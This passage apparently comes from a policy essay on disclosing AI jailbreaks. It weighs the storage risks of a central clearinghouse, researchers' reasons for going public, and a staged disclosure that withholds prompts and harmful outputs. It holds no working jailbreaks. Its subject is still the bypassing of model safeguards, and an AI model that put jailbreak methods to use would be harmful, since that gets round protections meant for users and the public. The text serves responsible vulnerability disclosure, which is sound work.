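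The most serious difficulty is storage. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not keeping reports centrally. A clearinghouse couldn't do this, because its staff would need working jailbreaks to grade them, and the data for training filters would be a large collection of attacks. Someone who stole that collection could use each attack until every vendor had blocked it. Any accurate weapon instructions in the files would stay dangerous even after that.

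The organisation could limit the damage by deleting harmful answers once a specialist had graded them, and by giving each developer only the data about its own models. It would still be an attractive target. Checking researchers' identities creates a similar but smaller problem, since some people report only if they can stay anonymous. The benefits probably justify these risks for universal jailbreaks, which several vendors need to hear about quickly, but not for narrow or trivial ones.

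### Publication as a last resort

Anyone can publish a problem without filling in a form, fitting a reporting program's scope or getting an editor's permission. Publication reaches every affected vendor at once, including ones the finder has never heard of. But it reaches criminals just as quickly, and vendors still have no obligation to respond.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that frustrated researchers publish anyway to get attention, to retaliate, or to force a quick fix. As an example of what can happen when vendors make legal threats or break their promises, they cite an independent researcher who recently made six Microsoft vulnerabilities public. They also note Anthropic's warning that, without legitimate channels that pay well, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Even a reckless public post is better than a secret sale in one respect, because the vendor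 can see it.

A researcher can get much of the benefit of publication with far less danger by leaving out the prompts and the dangerous answers. They could tell the vendors and CERT/CC when they intend to publish, and allow a few months, which was the usual embargo under the older security norms. If nobody has responded by then, they could announce which models are affected, what kind of harm is possible and when they told each company. Journalists, customers and regulators could then ask the vendor about the problem. The researcher should first check whether the vendor's safe harbour depends on permission to publish.

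Publishing the full method is easier to defend if the jailbreak produces only rude or trivial answers, or if it is already circulating widely and defenders need to know about it. But if a new method gives real help with a weapon, a researcher who has tried every vendor and CERT/CC without success should keep the method private and publish the record of who failed to answer.
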